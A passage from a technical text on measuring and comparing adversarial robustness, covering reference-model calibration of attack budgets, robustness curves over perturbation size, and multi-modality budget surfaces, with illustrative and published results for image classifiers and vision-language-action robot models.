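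| Invented model | Image, 2 levels | Image, 4 levels | Audio, 100 units | Audio, 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference R | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Reference S | 60% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Tested model | 70% | 50% | 65% | 45% |

If the image and audio budgets must each bring the reference model's score down to 60%, using R as the reference gives budgets of 4 levels for images and 100 units for audio. The tested model then scores 50% under the image attack and 65% under the audio attack, so it looks weakest on images. Using S instead gives budgets of 2 levels and 200 units, and the same model scores 70% and 45%, so it looks weakest on audio.

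Dividing by a reference model's score has the same effect, as the published *LIBERO-MOR* results show. The first column of figures gives the success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, averaged over the disturbances to each input. The other two give that rate as a share of another model's:

| Disturbed input | OpenVLA-OFT | Share of π0.5's success | Share of AVA-VLA's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 47.60% | 85% | 93% |
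| Instruction | 45.38% | 68% | 104% |
| Proprioception | 41.67% | 64% | 105% |

OpenVLA-OFT's weakest input is proprioception when π0.5 is the reference model, but camera images when AVA-VLA is the reference. AVA-VLA handles disturbed proprioception even worse than OpenVLA-OFT, so OpenVLA-OFT looks strong on that input by comparison.

Attacks that harm the reference models equally can harm a defended model very unequally. Dai and colleagues measure this with a stability constant. They take pairs of attacks for which the error rates of the specially trained ResNet-18s differ by at most three percentage points, and divide the difference in the defended model's accuracy by that difference in error. For the model with the best worst-case ratio, the largest result was 4,947. A 49-point gap in its accuracy would give about that value if the reference errors differed by 0.01 points.

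Calibration can still show in which modality a replacement would be better or worse than the model now in use, if that model is the reference. A tester can also rank defenses by giving them all the same calibrated budgets, and the reference then affects only how much each modality counts.

### Curves that do not cross

Some comparisons don't require choosing a budget at all. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing the score at a single ε with a curve over all of them. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, drew such curves for published CIFAR-10 models. Of 22 recent papers on robustness that they checked, 12 reported results for only one budget. These are the robust accuracies of four defenses at three common L-infinity budgets:

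| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins with adversarial training (MMR + AT) | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins in several norms (MMR-UNIV) | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best defense at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, so its ranking depends on the chosen ε. MMR + AT, however, beats MMR-UNIV at all three budgets. If it also does so at every other budget, no order-preserving change of units can reverse the result. If a new unit replaces ε with g(ε), where g always rises with ε, as it does when a tester multiplies by a positive constant or converts to multiples of a detection threshold, each defense's score at ε becomes its score at g(ε). The defense that was ahead at ε is therefore ahead by the same margin at g(ε).

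Testing a few budgets alone cannot establish which of two classifiers is more robust over a range of budgets. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint finite sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every budget in the first set and the other has the lower error at every budget in the second. Their construction places the two decision boundaries far apart on a line, with data points at alternating distances from them. As the budget grows, the attacker reaches a new point near one boundary, then one near the other, so the classifier with the lower error keeps changing.

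If models' success rates never rise as the perturbation budget grows, widely separated results can rule out a crossing between the tested budgets. When Chen and colleagues added typos to the instructions, π0.5 succeeded in 71.5%, 64.5% and 57.5% of trials at the three severities, and another model, UniVLA, in 52.5%, 37.5% and 32.5%. Under that assumption, π0.5 stays at or above 64.5% between the first two severities and UniVLA at or below 52.5%, so their curves cannot cross there. The same is true between the second and third. Under defocus blur, by contrast, π0.5 did better than a third model, TBD-VLA, at the mildest severity (72.5% against 69.0%) but worse at the next (27.0% against 69.5%).

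The protection doesn't extend to a change of norm, because a different norm can make different inputs the easiest to attack. Risse and colleagues describe two linear classifiers whose curves cross in L2 but not in L-infinity. A relative budget can cause the same problem. Suppose a quiet recording has a norm of 1 and a loud one has a norm of 10. Defense A withstands changes of up to 1.1 on the quiet recording and 2.1 on the loud one, while defense B withstands 2 and 1. At every absolute budget, A is right on at least as many recordings as B. As fractions of the signal, A's limits are 1.1 and 0.21 and B's are 2 and 0.1, so at λ = 1.5 B is right on the quiet recording and A is right on neither.

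The average of a curve depends on where the range of budgets ends, and that endpoint still has to be chosen. Risse and colleagues suggest basing the choice on how far apart the classes are. In a dataset of German traffic signs, the smallest L-infinity distance between two images of different classes is 0.07. A change of 0.035, or about 9/255, can turn either image into the one halfway between them, which no classifier can label correctly for both. In CIFAR-10 the smallest distance is 0.27, so the same limit is about 34/255. A range ending at 8/255 therefore nearly reaches the limit for traffic signs but covers only about a quarter of it for CIFAR-10.

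### Surfaces over several budgets

With two modalities, the curve becomes a surface that gives the robust accuracy for every pair of budgets (ε₁, ε₂), and each additional modality adds a dimension. If one defense is at least as accurate as another at every combination of budgets, it remains so under any order-preserving change of units in any modality. The certified frontiers in the previous section also allow comparisons without an exchange rate. Measuring the surface takes many attacks, since ten budgets in each of three modalities make 1,000 combinations.

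This protection covers attackers with a separate limit for each modality, but not an attacker who can divide a joint budget differently for each input. Suppose defense A withstands the image attack on 70 of 100 inputs and the audio attack on 70, and no input fails under both. Defense B withstands both attacks on the same 60 inputs. When the attacker uses both budgets in full, A is right on 40 inputs and B on 35, so A leads in this test as well as in the two single-modality tests. An attacker who can use either budget but not both picks the more harmful one for each input, which leaves A with 40 correct answers and B with 60, assuming that splitting the budget between the modalities causes no further errors. VARMAT's weighted attack also changed the ranking of defenses by dividing the budget differently.

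Comparisons between modalities lack this protection, even with complete curves for both. A tester can stretch the horizontal axis of one curve but not the other, and this can reverse the ranking, as it did for the linear model earlier. Matching budgets by equal damage amounts to stretching the audio axis until the reference model's two curves coincide.

Rescaling the budget axis does not change the lowest accuracy on a model's curve. If no audio attack, however large, can bring a model's accuracy below 48%, but image attacks can bring it to 10%, then images are the weaker modality against an unlimited attacker, whatever the units. At smaller budgets, the order still depends on how budgets are converted between modalities.
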